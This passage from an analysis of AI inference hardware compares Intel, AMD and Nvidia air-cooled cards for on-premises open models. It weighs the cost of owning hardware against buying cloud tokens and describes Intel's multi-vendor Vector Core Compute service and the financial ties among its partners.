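The second type of buyer is a company that wants to run open models in its own building, with about 10 kilowatts per cabinet and fan cooling. Bob Venero, chief executive of the reseller Future Tech Enterprise, told Martin that such customers "blew through their token budgets" by letting agents run without limits. They now want to control costs by running agents and models internally. Venero hears from many customers, but he also has a financial interest in the trend because resellers earn money by installing equipment in customers' buildings.

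All three vendors have an air-cooled card for this company. The table compares them for a dense model with 300 billion parameters, stored at 8 bits each. Software usually divides a model evenly among two, four or eight cards, so the example uses four wherever one isn't enough. The speeds are upper limits that ignore communication between cards. AMD's figures are estimates based on a larger GPU in the same series and a similar Nvidia card.

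| | Intel, 480 GB | Intel, 160 GB | AMD MI350P | Nvidia RTX Pro 6000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cards | 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Memory left for conversations | 180 GB | 340 GB | About 276 GB | 84 GB |
| Maximum power of the cards | 350 W | 1,400 W | About 2,400 W | 2,400 W |
| Tokens per second for one user | 5 | 20 | About 53 | 21 |

Four of Intel's own cards would nearly match Nvidia's speed with 42% less power and four times as much memory for conversations. But Intel has shipped only samples, according to 권 (2026) in *인텔, AI 추론용 GPU 'D시리즈' 공개…에이전틱 AI 시장 공략*, and neither version has a public price. AMD's card is probably the fastest, and it could run in an ordinary server, with no wait for a Helion rack, which Udinmwen warned might be too much for traditional data centers.

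Nvidia's card has been on sale since 2025 and has the most mature software, so it is the safest choice for a company that must start now. A company that can wait until 2027 has good reason to test Intel's card, especially if electricity or long conversations limit what it can do. Nvidia's argument about designing a whole data center is mostly irrelevant to both kinds of buyer, because they already have buildings and need a few cards that fit their servers.

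The move saves money only if the card, including its share of the server, electricity and staff, costs less than buying the same tokens from a cloud company. If a cloud company charges $1 per million output tokens for the same open model, the 480-gigabyte card's estimated 24 million tokens a day at full load would be worth about $35,000 over four years, before counting the input tokens that the cloud company would also charge for. If employees keep the card busy only a fifth of the time, the output would be worth about $7,000.

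The comparison changes a lot if the company now pays $15 per million output tokens for a frontier model, because four years of output at full load would cost over $500,000. But nearly all of the saving comes from switching to the open model, which the company could rent from a cloud provider without buying hardware. The company would also have to check that the open model does the work well enough, since repeated failures use up tokens and employees' time.

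Better reasons to own the hardware are that sensitive data can stay in the building and spending has a ceiling. Agents that run out of control have to wait in a queue for the company's own cards instead of running up a cloud bill. A spending limit on the cloud account would solve the budget problem more cheaply, so Venero's customers should try that before they order a server.

### Rivals that need each other

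Intel's most ambitious inference project depends on Nvidia. At the Computex trade show in June 2026, Intel presented Vector Core Compute, a cloud service for companies that run AI models. It was a joint project with the investment firms Vista Equity Partners and Cambium Capital, according to Gülen (2026), in *Intel unveils new AI infrastructure and Xeon 6+ at Computex 2026*. The service uses three companies' chips for different parts of the work:

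1. Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs process the prompt.
2. Chips from the startup SambaNova generate the answer. Their design passes data directly from one operation to the next, which reduces trips to memory.
3. Intel's Xeon processors coordinate the work and run ordinary programs.

The GPUs must send their intermediate results to SambaNova's chips, but the delay can be small. In the median model call that Zhu and colleagues recorded, only 875 tokens were new. If both kinds of chip keep results from the earlier conversation, the GPUs need to send about 0.3 gigabytes for a model like Llama 3.3 70B. That takes 3 milliseconds over an 800-gigabit link.

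Intel said the service, which runs in a Los Angeles data center, had delivered the fastest enterprise inference of any architecture on the MiniMax 2.5 model. The service's first commercial customer is Together.ai, which hosts open models. If the speed claim is right, it counts against Nvidia's argument for a single system, because a mix of chips from three companies beat systems from one supplier. But the claim covers only one model, and Intel had an obvious interest in the result.

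The partners also have financial ties. Intel, Vista and Cambium took part in SambaNova's February 2026 funding round, and Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, has chaired SambaNova's board. Vista got early access to the service for the more than 90 companies it owns, so some of the first demand may come from a SambaNova investor. Intel and its partners were still promoting this approach at a conference in September, according to Intel (2026).

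The project closely follows a plan that Intel showed at the 2025 OCP summit, which assigned prompt processing to a GPU with strong arithmetic performance, text generation to a GPU with better memory, and sandboxes to CPUs (Intel, 2025). In Vector Core Compute, Intel supplies only the CPUs. The D-series could eventually replace Nvidia's GPUs for prompt processing, where its slow memory matters least. Intel also designed a rack that combines Xeon processors with a newer SambaNova chip.

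Several server makers support both Intel and AMD. Martin listed Asus, Cisco, Dell, HPE, Lenovo and Supermicro among the hardware makers helping Intel bring the D-series to market, and all of them except Asus have also expressed support for AMD's Helion. Foxconn will manufacture Intel's rack systems and plans to support Helion too. A server maker loses little by endorsing several designs and building whichever one customers order, so these lists are poor evidence of which strategy will win.

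Nvidia has a stake in its rival Intel through a September 2025 agreement to buy $5 billion of Intel stock. Intel also agreed to build x86 server CPUs for Nvidia's AI systems that connect to Nvidia's GPUs through NVLink. Two days before the 2026 summit, HardverFokusz.hu ran an unconfirmed headline that Nvidia might also use Foveros, Intel's method for stacking pieces of silicon in one package. The CPU agreement alone could change the hyperscaler's choice, because an operator whose tools run only on x86 could put Intel processors in an Nvidia rack. Intel would then earn money from a system that competes with its own.
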